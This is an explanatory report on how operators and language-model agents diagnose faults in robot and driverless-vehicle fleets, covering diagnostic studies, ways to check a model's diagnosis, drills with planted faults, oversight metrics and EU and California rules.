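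The usual response is to train operators. *Human Factors*, guidance from the offshore industry safety body Step Change in Safety, calls for practice with less frequent and unusual alarms. Bainbridge recommended simulators and a short period of manual control in each shift. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so operators need general strategies for finding causes as well as set responses.

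Robot companies have an advantage in training operators because they keep recordings of real failures. An instructor can give trainees the original ticket and recording from an old case, without the answer, and see whether they find the cause. Companies could also adapt Bainbridge's manual period by having operators diagnose a small share of the faults that the software could have diagnosed, without seeing its suggestions. Those robots would stand still a little longer, so companies would have to choose ones that aren't blocking anyone.

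For plants whose safety depends on a person's response, HSE's *Control systems* typically assumes that the operator will fail to act correctly one time in ten. Even with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the lowest failure rate it allows is about one in a hundred.

These are planning assumptions for industrial plants, so they don't predict how often someone will misjudge a picture of a school bus. Even if they did apply, a second operator could reduce one error in ten to one in a hundred only if the two made their mistakes independently. Two people who look at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake, so the second should have a different camera view or an earlier frame.

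## Using language models to read the logs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can go through a long log far faster than a person and describe it in ordinary words. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on this use. Roughly two-thirds of the work is about spotting unusual messages or putting messages into a standard format. Research on explaining what caused a failure is a smaller share but has grown quickly.

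### From a recording to a ranked list of causes

An engineer can't simply hand the model the whole recording from one of Volvo's mining trucks, because language models often miss a key fact in a very long input. A typical system therefore works in four stages:

1. Ordinary code picks out the evidence. It searches for error messages around the reported time and uses fixed rules or statistics to flag unusual values.
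2. Code or the model condenses that evidence. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, describe a tool for investigating failed overnight tests at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Keeping only the time and text of each message cut the log material by about 80%. In a ROS log, the same filter would also remove the severity and the node's name, so a robot team should keep at least the name.
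3. The model looks up whatever else it needs. A model that can run tools, and choose the next one from the results, is called an agent. Here the tools search the logs and open the source code.
4. The model reports several possible causes, with the most likely at the top and the supporting log lines beside each.

A mistake in an early stage affects everything after it. Volvo's code flags deviations from expected behaviour, so the model's initial evidence may not show that a message never arrived, as Seegers and colleagues acknowledge.

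### ROS Help Desk

Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana built ROS Help Desk for people who don't know ROS well. Two small programs monitor the robot continuously. One checks `/rosout` for exceptions and fatal errors, and the other checks the camera and laser scanner for missing frames, blank images and invalid readings. When either finds a problem, it sends a description to an agent, which can use ROS's diagnostic tools, read the robot's source code and search a database of earlier errors and their fixes.

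The operator sees a pop-up and can ignore it, ask questions or let the system attempt a repair. The wording depends on the operator's stated experience. A beginner gets an explanation of what a node is, while an expert gets a compact list of the topics it uses. Operators should be as cautious with the repair button as with a restart.

The researchers tested ROS Help Desk on a simulated wheeled robot. They added a program that could corrupt, delay or drop data from the camera or the scanner before it reached the rest of the software. Together with crashed nodes, this gave seven types of fault, and the system detected all seven. They compared it with ROSA, the agent they had built it on, which has no monitoring programs. Even when they asked ROSA directly whether the data contained an error, it identified only the two corruption faults, or 29% of the total. It did so by printing the data as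 text, where the same value appeared repeatedly.

Most of this difference probably comes from the monitoring programs, which look for much the same faults as the researchers injected. The result is good evidence for running such monitors, but a robot in regular use will also have faults that nobody wrote a monitor for.

The researchers then had the system write five debugging reports for each type of fault and scored them on eight criteria, based on guidelines written by experts:

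| What the report should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Name the right topic | 97% |
| Identify the type of fault | 89% |
| Name the right node | 83% |
| Recommend further action | 77% |
| Suggest possible causes | 69% |
| Run diagnostic checks | 61% |
| Present results that support one of the causes | 51% |
| Identify the true cause | 18% |
| Average of all eight | 68% |

The 18% is easy to misread because the true cause in this experiment was the researchers' own fault-injecting program, which no robot in service would have. The system could find it only by reading the source code, and it never did so for camera faults. Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana did not treat this criterion as a main measure, and without it the average rises to about 75%.

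However, the highest scores are for identifying the fault's location and type, and the monitors had already supplied much of that. A camera image can arrive late because of an overloaded processor, a bad cable or a network fault. The experiment included none of these, so it doesn't show how often the system would find a real cause. The 51% is more informative because it means the reports suggested causes more reliably than they supported them with test results. Some sessions also failed for trivial reasons, such as a tool rejecting a node's name because of a missing or extra slash at the front.

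A second language model scored the system on the last five criteria, and the researchers found its scores agreed reasonably well with their own judgement. Three people who use ROS daily tried the system on corrupted camera images and rated it 4 out of 5 on average.

### Models that settle on an early theory

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses to see where models go wrong. They used 300 faults from two cloud applications, which, like ROS robots, consist of many small programs that depend on each other. Six open-source models each received the alerts that a fault had set off, could see which parts depended on which, and had to suggest three explanations. At best, the three included the right place and type of fault in 36% of cases on the smaller application and 9% on the larger one.

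A different model, GPT-5, then checked 3,073 of the written-out investigations for 16 kinds of mistake. The two that matter most for an operator are anchoring, where the model under review settles on one explanation early and neglects the others, and failure to update, where it keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts. A correct answer was at least 45% less likely when either mistake was present. This is a correlation, and a difficult fault might cause both the mistake and the wrong answer. The models reviewed were also small by current standards.

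The models often did better without traces, because traces led them to concentrate on the path of each request and overlook other connections. By contrast, the students in Song and colleagues' experiment solved far more robot faults with traces than without them.

An agent's early theory can come from the wording of the bug report. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) describes a bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The bug report emphasised "quorum", which is how the servers agree with each other, so agents often searched only the quorum folder, when the fault was in the folder above it.

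Better agent design can prevent some of these mistakes. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 diagnoses and found that in failed investigations, agents often retrieved the decisive evidence but didn't use it. Adding safeguards against the common mistakes improved accuracy in all 14 combinations of models and agent designs tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Different models also made more similar mistakes when they shared an agent design than when they didn't, which suggests that the design has a large effect on which mistakes they make.

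### How Volvo's workflow guards against it

Seegers and colleagues had seen the same problems in their early trials at Volvo Autonomous Solutions. A single agent made errors when the ticket gave the wrong time, adopted the reporter's suspected cause, and stopped at the first plausible explanation. They designed their workflow to address these problems.

Ordinary code searches the recording once for the last normal moment and the first error, then selects the unusual signals and events between them. A language model condenses these into two files, an event chain and a list of every subsystem's state at the two moments. In an earlier version, each part of the workflow searched the recording separately, at a median cost of about $21 per incident. Sharing the two files cut the median cost to $8.69.

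When a ticket arrives, a model rewrites it as a neutral description of what people observed. If the reporter also suggested a cause, the model saves that theory separately and gives it to only one "analyst", a session of the model that must look for evidence both for and against it. The other analysts run in separate sessions and don't receive the theory.

Six of the twelve test tickets contained the reporter's theory of the fault. For the truck that drove onto a ramp edge, a single agent gave three explanations, all of which followed the reporter in blaming speed control or braking. The workflow's neutral description kept the fact that the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit but left out the reporter's claim about why this mattered. One analyst then traced the excess speed to the search for undrivable ground, which had switched off. For the tilting trailer, the analyst testing the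 reporter's theory found the real fault while disproving the theory, and three other analysts found the fault independently.

A third case shows why the workflow keeps the reporter's theory. Only the analyst that had seen the theory found the cause, and both experts who judged the results gave that analyst's explanation full marks. The weak point is the rewriting, because a theory phrased as an observation, such as "the brakes failed", could end up in the neutral description unchanged.

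Different analysts use different methods, so that they don't all stop at the same explanation:

| Analyst | Method |
|---|---|
| Structured | Builds a timeline and a fault tree, which branches from the symptom down to the conditions that could produce it |
| Creative | Asks "why?" repeatedly, and compares where the fault occurred with where it could have occurred but didn't |
| Code | Follows log messages back to the program that wrote them |
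| Regression | Looks for recent code changes that might have introduced the fault |
| Theory | Tests the reporter's explanation, if there is one |

Each analyst must list the evidence against its explanation, or state that it found none. The explanation must also fit the physical scene and the order of events. The workflow merges explanations that describe the same fault. A separate model then scores them, because a model's confidence in its own answer is unreliable. A fixed formula combines this score with the number of analysts that reached the explanation.

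Ranking explanations by agreement is useful, but it can put a correct explanation below wrong ones. The correct explanation for the ramp edge came third because only one analyst had found it. The analysts are also less independent than five engineers would be, since they are all the same model and start from the same event chain. If the event chain leaves out the decisive event, they may all miss it.

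### What it found in 12 incidents

Seegers and colleagues tested the workflow on 12 past incidents with known fixes. For each one, they restored the truck's source code to its state just before the fix and hid everything that came later. They compared the workflow with a single agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, and the same tools. Each could suggest three explanations.

| Result for 12 incidents | Workflow | Single agent |
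|---|---|---|
| Right module (a large section of the code) | 11 | 9 |
| Right file | 10 | 8 |
| Right function within the file | 6 | 4 |
| Right file in the top-ranked explanation | 8 | 6 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

The workflow's lead over the single agent is small. Only the workflow found the right file in three incidents, and only the single agent found it in one. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The workflow cost just under $50 extra for each additional file found, which is little compared with an engineer's time. But the same money would have paid for about nine runs of the single agent, and the study did not test whether pooling those runs would have done as well.

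At Westermo, dividing the work among agents did not help. Six employees rated reports on two real test failures and saw no consistent difference between those from a single agent and those from a team. The team took about 130 seconds per report, compared with 40 for the single agent, and cost about twice as much. Westermo's agents had only a few tools and two kinds of evidence, so specialized agents were less useful there than at Volvo.

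The workflow can find the right file and still explain the failure wrongly. Two engineers from the truck software team compared its explanations with the real fixes and scored them from 1 to 5. A score of 4 meant that an engineer who followed the explanation would make the fix in the right place. One engineer gave at least one explanation a 4 or better in 9 of the 12 incidents, and the other did so in 4. The more lenient engineer accepted everything the stricter one did, so they differed in how much they demanded of an explanation. In three incidents, the workflow named the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted its account of the failure.

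The engineers did not rate the single agent's explanations, so the study cannot show which system explained the failures better. They were more positive about the event chains. Each engineer judged that the chain at least narrowed the search to the right area in 9 of the 12 incidents, and neither found one misleading. However, they already knew the answer, which makes a useful clue easier to recognise.

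Whether such a system reduces the operator's workload depends a great deal on which engineer is right. Suppose that diagnosing a failure from the log takes 8 minutes, and that reading and checking the model's report takes 3. If the report is wrong, the operator has lost 3 minutes and still has to read the log:

average time = 3 + 8 × (share of reports that are wrong)

If 9 reports in 12 are right, the average is 5 minutes. For robots that run for 30 minutes between requests, this raises the fan-out from 4.75 to 7. If only 4 in 12 are right, the average is 8 minutes and 20 seconds, which is slightly worse than having no model. The model saves time only if more than three-eighths of its reports are right. This assumes that the check catches every wrong report and that wrong reports are useless, but Volvo's event chains suggest that even a wrong report can shorten the search.

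### Finding the failures that keep coming back

A fleet's failures also form patterns that don't show up in a single incident. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, look for these patterns in recordings of many failures, mostly using camera images.

The method starts from the image at the moment of failure and keeps earlier and later images only where the scene has clearly changed. A model that handles both images and text then writes an explanation of each failure. Another model groups the explanations several times, with differently worded instructions each time, and merges the results into one list of failure types. Finally, it assigns each failure to a type or marks it as an outlier.

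On a collection of kitchen-robot failures, the list covered all eight types that experts had defined. The individual explanations were less reliable, matching the experts' reasons in 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of those from a real robot, as judged by another model. Gupta and colleagues warn that the model can produce plausible but wrong explanations, and that no single list of types is the correct one.

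The list can still be useful when some explanations are wrong. The researchers applied the method to a simulated robot that kept colliding with things in offices, and got collision types such as thin protruding objects, blank walls and narrow gaps. They then collected 40,000 extra training samples in places with such features, and retraining cut the robot's failure rate from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples spread evenly around the building reduced it only to 34%.

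For a delivery company, such a list would show which faults are worth repairing before they generate hundreds more requests. It would also suggest new error codes for faults the designers had not foreseen. An engineer should look at several recordings from each group before giving the group a code, because a model can make the same mistake about every recording in it.

### Checking a model's diagnosis

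Westermo's employees found the evidence among the most useful parts of the reports, even when they rejected the proposed cause. They also warned that a wrong diagnosis can keep influencing an investigation after people have put the report aside. One of them said that if a report describes something as normal, "you might not even think about looking there". The overtrust that Banerjee and colleagues suspected in their study would make this worse.

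Once the robot is safe, an operator should therefore check a diagnosis before acting on it. Suppose a model reports that robot 31, the invented hospital robot with ten messages, stopped because its laser scanner failed, and recommends replacing it.

1. Trace each claim to a log line. The operator opens the line and checks the robot, the time and the wording. Riddell and colleagues' models sometimes invented evidence or reversed the order of events, and some of the Westermo reports gave times that made the lines hard to find. A claim with no line behind it is a guess. For robot 31, the log does contain "Laser scanner: no data", but this records missing data and not a broken scanner. The power board had also reported low voltage 0.3 seconds earlier.

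2. Ask for rival causes. It is best to do this in a new session that contains the observations but not the first answer, as Volvo does with the reporter's theory. The operator should also ask what would count against the leading cause. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, build this question into their system. One of their examples is a water pump that sometimes fails to start. A lasting blockage is a possible cause, but it becomes less likely if the pump delivers water normally once it is running. Robot 31's rival causes include a failing battery and a loose power cable.

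3. Test before acting. The test should give a different result for each cause. A technician could connect robot 31's scanner to a separate power supply. If it then works, the scanner is fine and the fault is in the robot's power.

4. After the repair, look for a second fault. A robot that works again may still have a fault that shows only under other conditions.

The best evidence for the last two steps comes from Dan (2026), in *RoboDx*, who planted known faults in the navigation software of a simulated robot. Four recent models received measurements of the faulty robot and a list of possible causes. They named the true cause in only 27 to 38 of 94 cases, although the measurements were enough to identify it whenever any test could. When Dan also gave them the simulator's results for every cause on the list, they named the true cause in 89 to 94 cases.

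With those results, the task is a simple comparison that needs no language model. Asking the models to predict the results themselves gave no detectable improvement. They could match a cause to its effects but could not reliably predict those effects, so an operator should get the prediction from a simulator or an experiment. But a company rarely has an exact simulator or a complete list of causes. Just over half of the cases had two faults, and the instructions never mentioned this possibility, which probably lowered the scores.

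In one of Dan's cases, a test misled Claude Opus 5.5. The robot steered too weakly and was also missing a rule that slowed it down in turns. The model sent it down a long straight, saw that it stayed within its top speed, and ruled out the missing rule as a fault. But another line of code still limited the top speed, so the result would have been the same with or without the rule.

*DistDebug-Bench* found that agents sometimes gave up on testing because they tried to recreate the whole incident when checking one component would have been enough.

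Opus also repaired the software when it could see the code. In 49 of the 50 cases with two faults, the repaired robot passed every hidden check, including 21 simulated trips. Only 17 of those repairs removed both faults, so passing the checks doesn't show that a robot is free of faults. Most of the remaining faults were settings whose correct values weren't in the instructions, so leaving them was not always a failure of diagnosis.

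An operator can do the first two steps from a desk, but the others usually need a technician or an engineer. The report should stay attached to the ticket, with each claim marked as checked or unchecked, so that the next person doesn't mistake a guess for a finding.

### The log that the agent writes

An agent also produces its own log, usually called a trace, which records every search it made, every result and the reasoning in between. When a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, someone may have to read the trace too.

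Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts analyse 150 traces by hand. The traces came from teams of agents working on programming and mathematics and averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The experts identified 14 kinds of failure, such as repeating steps or not recognising that a task was finished. Each expert spent over 20 hours on the work. If they divided the traces equally, that allowed about 48 minutes per trace, or five lines a second, so they can't have read every line closely.

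Cemri and colleagues then used another language model to label more than 1,600 traces. In a test, 94% of its labels matched the experts', but it missed almost a quarter of the failures the experts had marked.

Volvo's workflow reduces the need for a long trace because it saves each stage's result in a separate file. An engineer who knows the real cause can check the event chain first. If the decisive event is missing, the code that selected the evidence needs work. If the event is there but no analyst used it, the problem is in the analysis. If an analyst found the cause but it ranked low, as with the ramp edge, the ranking needs to change.

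## Testing whether the oversight works

A company can have enough operators, clear alerts and a language model to analyze its logs, and still not know how often its people miss a fault or blame the wrong part. Closed tickets are poor evidence that diagnoses were correct. If a technician replaces a scanner and happens to push a loose power cable back into place, the robot works again and the scanner appears to have been the problem. Anyone evaluating the operation, inside or outside the company, needs measures that would get worse if diagnoses became less accurate.

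### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Minutes from the start of the fault until a person or monitor registers it | Extra alarms shorten it, even if most are false |
| Time to a correct diagnosis | Minutes from noticing until someone names the real cause | Leaving out unsolved faults flatters a weak team |
| Confident wrong diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses as a share of those that operators marked "certain" | Operators can reach zero by never marking anything "certain" |
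| Repeat faults | Share of closed faults whose cause returns within 30 days | A new label for the old cause hides the repeat |
| Requests per robot-hour | Requests for help ÷ hours that robots spent working | Counting parked robots lowers it, and so does letting robots take more risks |
| Robots left waiting | Stopped robots that nobody has begun to help, at the day's worst moment | A daily average hides the peak, and an automatic reply can pass for help |

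Average time to a correct diagnosis can make the better team look slower, because it leaves out faults that a team never solves. Suppose two teams each get ten faults. Both solve six in 4 minutes each, but Team A never solves the other four, while Team B solves them in 20 minutes each. Team A's average is 4 minutes and Team B's is 10.4. The share of faults each team diagnoses correctly within 30 minutes, 60% for A and 100% for B, gives the right ranking.

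Software updates can distort all six measures. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE, warn against combining figures from before and after an update. If a new version changes what the robots ask about, a yearly average that covers both versions won't describe either one accurately.

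### A drill with known faults

The time-to-notice measure and the two diagnosis measures require a known cause and starting time, which real failures often lack. Even people who know the fix can disagree about whether a diagnosis was good enough, as the two Volvo engineers did. In a drill, the company plants the fault, so the scorers know its cause and when it started.

1. Write the answers first. For each fault, the organisers record the cause, the least precise diagnosis they will accept and the right response. Some faults should raise no alarm. Some drills should contain no fault at all, such as a robot that is waiting on purpose, or operators who call every stop a breakdown will get a perfect score.

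2. Plant the fault safely. Replaying an old recording on an operator's console endangers nobody. On a live robot, the organisers can use a program that delays, corrupts or drops sensor data, like the one in the ROS Help Desk experiment. The robot should be in a closed area with someone beside the emergency stop.

3. Give no warning. Operators should know that the company runs drills, but not which request is one. The shift leader does know, and can cancel a drill if real work builds up. Operators should also get only the data they would have in a real case. Rudin and colleagues explain that driverless cars usually upload their full logs by cable at the depot and send only selected data while driving, so an operator who has the whole recording is taking an easier test.

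4. Score each step separately. A restart that gets the robot moving counts as a recovery, not as a diagnosis. The scorers should record the times for noticing, diagnosing and responding, and ask how certain the operator is before revealing the answer.

5. Vary the load. The same fault should come up on a quiet night, on an ordinary day and during a rehearsed surge.

Other conditions besides load are worth varying. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) adapt a list of factors from the study of human error in industries such as nuclear power and shipping. Their list for people who assist driverless cars includes task complexity, task switching, network delay and the number of vehicles per operator. They did not measure how much each factor matters, so a company has to find out by changing one factor at a time.

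In some research, poor communication and coordination contributed more to accidents than a lack of technical knowledge. Some drills should therefore continue until a technician has received the diagnosis and can repeat it correctly.

### What a clean record proves

If operators miss a share p of all faults, the chance that they get through n drills without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

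p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 drills, the answer is 9.5%. A handy approximation is 3 ÷ n, which gives 10%.

| Drills without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A team that passes 30 drills in a row may still miss one fault in ten. If it misses one of the 30, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 15%. Thirty drills without a miss are therefore barely enough to support HSE's ordinary planning figure of one failure in ten. Supporting its best figure, one in a hundred, takes about 300 drills without a miss.

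Running 300 drills is feasible for the fleet of 200 robots. At 9 minutes each, they take 45 hours, or about 11 drills for each of the 28 people who staff the seven positions. Comparisons take more drills. To have a good chance of showing that new training cut the miss rate from 20% to 10%, the company would need about 200 drills before the training and 200 after it. With only ten drills a month, a change in the miss rate from one month to the next means almost nothing.

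The formula also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real faults. Thirty drills with the same loose cable mostly test whether operators recognise that one fault.

### Counting stops from outside

Outsiders can't run such drills, so they count incidents on the street. The California Public Utilities Commission counts stoppage events, the measure behind Waymo's blackout figure. The measure's 120-second limit is easy to check, but it is harder to establish whether a car that received outside help could have proceeded without it.

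Waymo raised this objection in September 2024, along with its call for expert review, before the commission adopted the measure. The objection is reasonable when a car is stuck behind a stationary vehicle, which may have been about to move anyway. It is weaker when a car requests confirmation at a dark traffic light, because the car needs the answer even if its software has already assessed the intersection correctly.

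An independent expert could review a random sample of stops instead of all of them. Reviewing 100 of the blackout's 1,593 stops would be enough to estimate the share that needed help to within about 10 percentage points. At ten minutes per stop, the sample would take about 17 hours, compared with 266 hours for all 1,593.

The two-minute threshold can also hide long total delays. Suppose one fleet has 100 stops of 110 seconds each, and another has 90 stops of 20 seconds and ten of 130 seconds. The first fleet has no reportable stoppage events and the second could have ten, although the first stood still for more than three times as long in total. Rudin and colleagues propose reporting the distribution of response times, with no threshold. They would include every unplanned stop in the roadway except those for traffic lights, congestion and passengers getting in or out. Nobody would have to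 judge whether the car needed help, but someone would still have to decide which stops were due to congestion.

The figures also have to be public. Waymo first claimed that its stoppage data were confidential, then voluntarily released the blackout total. But it reserved the right to keep the figures in its quarterly reports confidential, so outsiders may never see the count for an ordinary day.

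### MITRE's ten metrics

Rudin and colleagues visited two operations centres for driverless vehicles, drew on colleagues' experience at others, and compared them with control rooms in aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Their advice covers remote assistance, rider support, performance monitoring, incident response, resilience, staffing ratios and organisational culture. They recommend that companies treat remote assistance as critical to safety until they have enough evidence that it adds no risk. Companies in the industry supported the work, which may explain the researchers' access to the centres, but the report is not equivalent to a regulator's inspection.

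They found that companies often build the tools for remote assistance first and think about metrics afterwards. Their own list has ten:

| Subject | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles | Time until a stopped vehicle moves or staff recover it; number of vehicles that need a local team |
| Safety | Disruptions to emergency responders; collisions just after remote assistance; safe stops that remote staff had to order |
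| Areas to avoid | Time to send a closed area to the fleet; vehicles that enter it anyway |
| Learning | New incidents from a problem the company had already identified |
| Availability | Downtime of the operations centre; downtime of the fleet |

Companies should divide the counts by miles driven, fleet size or number of operators, so that a fleet does not look worse just because it has grown.

None of the ten metrics directly measures whether an operator's answer was correct. The agent's wrong "no" in Austin did not cause a collision, so it would not have counted under the safety metrics. It might have counted under learning, because Waymo had already issued a recall over school buses. An operation could score well on all ten while its operators often misjudged what they saw, as long as there were no collisions.

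Training and certification partly fill this gap. Rudin and colleagues suggest a test like the one for US airline dispatchers, who fail the whole test if they fail any single task. They also recommend simulating uncommon real cases in which operators felt unsure.

### The dispute over how often people step in

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff help the vehicles. His office's report gives no reasons for the refusals, but Rudin and colleagues had argued in October 2025 against using this number.

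One example is a vehicle blocking one side of a two-lane road, which a driverless car can pass only by crossing the double yellow line. One company has its cars ask a remote assistant for permission each time. Another has tested the manoeuvre extensively and lets its cars go ahead alone. Even if both fleets used identical cars, met the obstacle equally often and passed it equally safely, the first would report far more requests. It might even be the safer fleet. If regulators ranked companies by the number of requests, they would reward those whose cars ask less, including cars that should have asked.

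Markey's office answers that companies make bold claims about safety and autonomy, so the public deserves to know how much those claims depend on people. It says lawmakers and regulators need the number to understand the risks. It is most concerned about Tesla's refusal, because Tesla's staff can drive the cars remotely and the company sells a system called "Full Self-Driving" that a person must supervise constantly.

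Rudin and colleagues make a good case against using the number of requests to rank safety, but their argument doesn't justify keeping the number secret. Multiplying it by the time each request takes gives the operators' workload, which people need to know to judge whether a company has enough staff. Outsiders can only estimate that workload from figures such as Waymo's mileage. A company could publish its requests per hour by type, along with its response times and drill results. A high request rate would then do little harm to a company that answers quickly and correctly.

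### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. Their design must let people understand their limits, override them and stop them, and must help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A company that uses such a system must assign competent, trained people to oversee it and must keep the logs under its own control for at least six months. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval rules. The original Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as machinery from August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone both dates, so the dates for a company with delivery robots depend on the amended text.

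California's rules for driverless vehicles are more specific. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a major revision on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*).

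Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, remote assistants may handle only the types of request their company has trained and certified them to handle. Companies must keep records of which types each assistant can handle, and must explain to the DMV how they decide how many assistants to have available. The section on remote assistants sets no minimum number. It requires assistants to have a valid driving licence, and the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one counts, according to California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

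A company that applies for a permit must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. For driverless vehicles, the safety case must cover what triggers a request for help, the response times, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. It must also explain how the company tests its incident plans, for example with simulations or dry runs, and how it investigates root causes. The DMV can therefore ask whether a company runs drills, but the public may not learn the answer, because companies can redact confidential business information from the version that can be disclosed.

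The revision also replaced reports on disengagements, the occasions when a car left automatic mode, with reports on "vehicle immobilizations" and other events. An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. This is much narrower than the utilities commission's stoppage event. At most about 63 of the blackout's 1,593 stops would have qualified, because the other cars drove on by themselves. The reporting form is less clear than the definition, since it also lists a command from a remote assistant as a way of moving the car.

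Each report states how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked emergency vehicles or stood on rail tracks. It also states whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other at the same time, which would help an outsider spot a shared cause.

Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer the emergency line within 30 seconds, and emergency dispatchers can test this at any hour by timing a call. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, though the California Assembly Transportation Committee points out that the notice carries no specified penalty. The DMV, however, can now limit a company's fleet size, hours or area, while before it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

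California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a data recorder that stores technical information about the car's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. That definition doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, or one that blocks a fire engine without touching it. An investigator of either incident would depend on whatever logs the company had chosen to keep.
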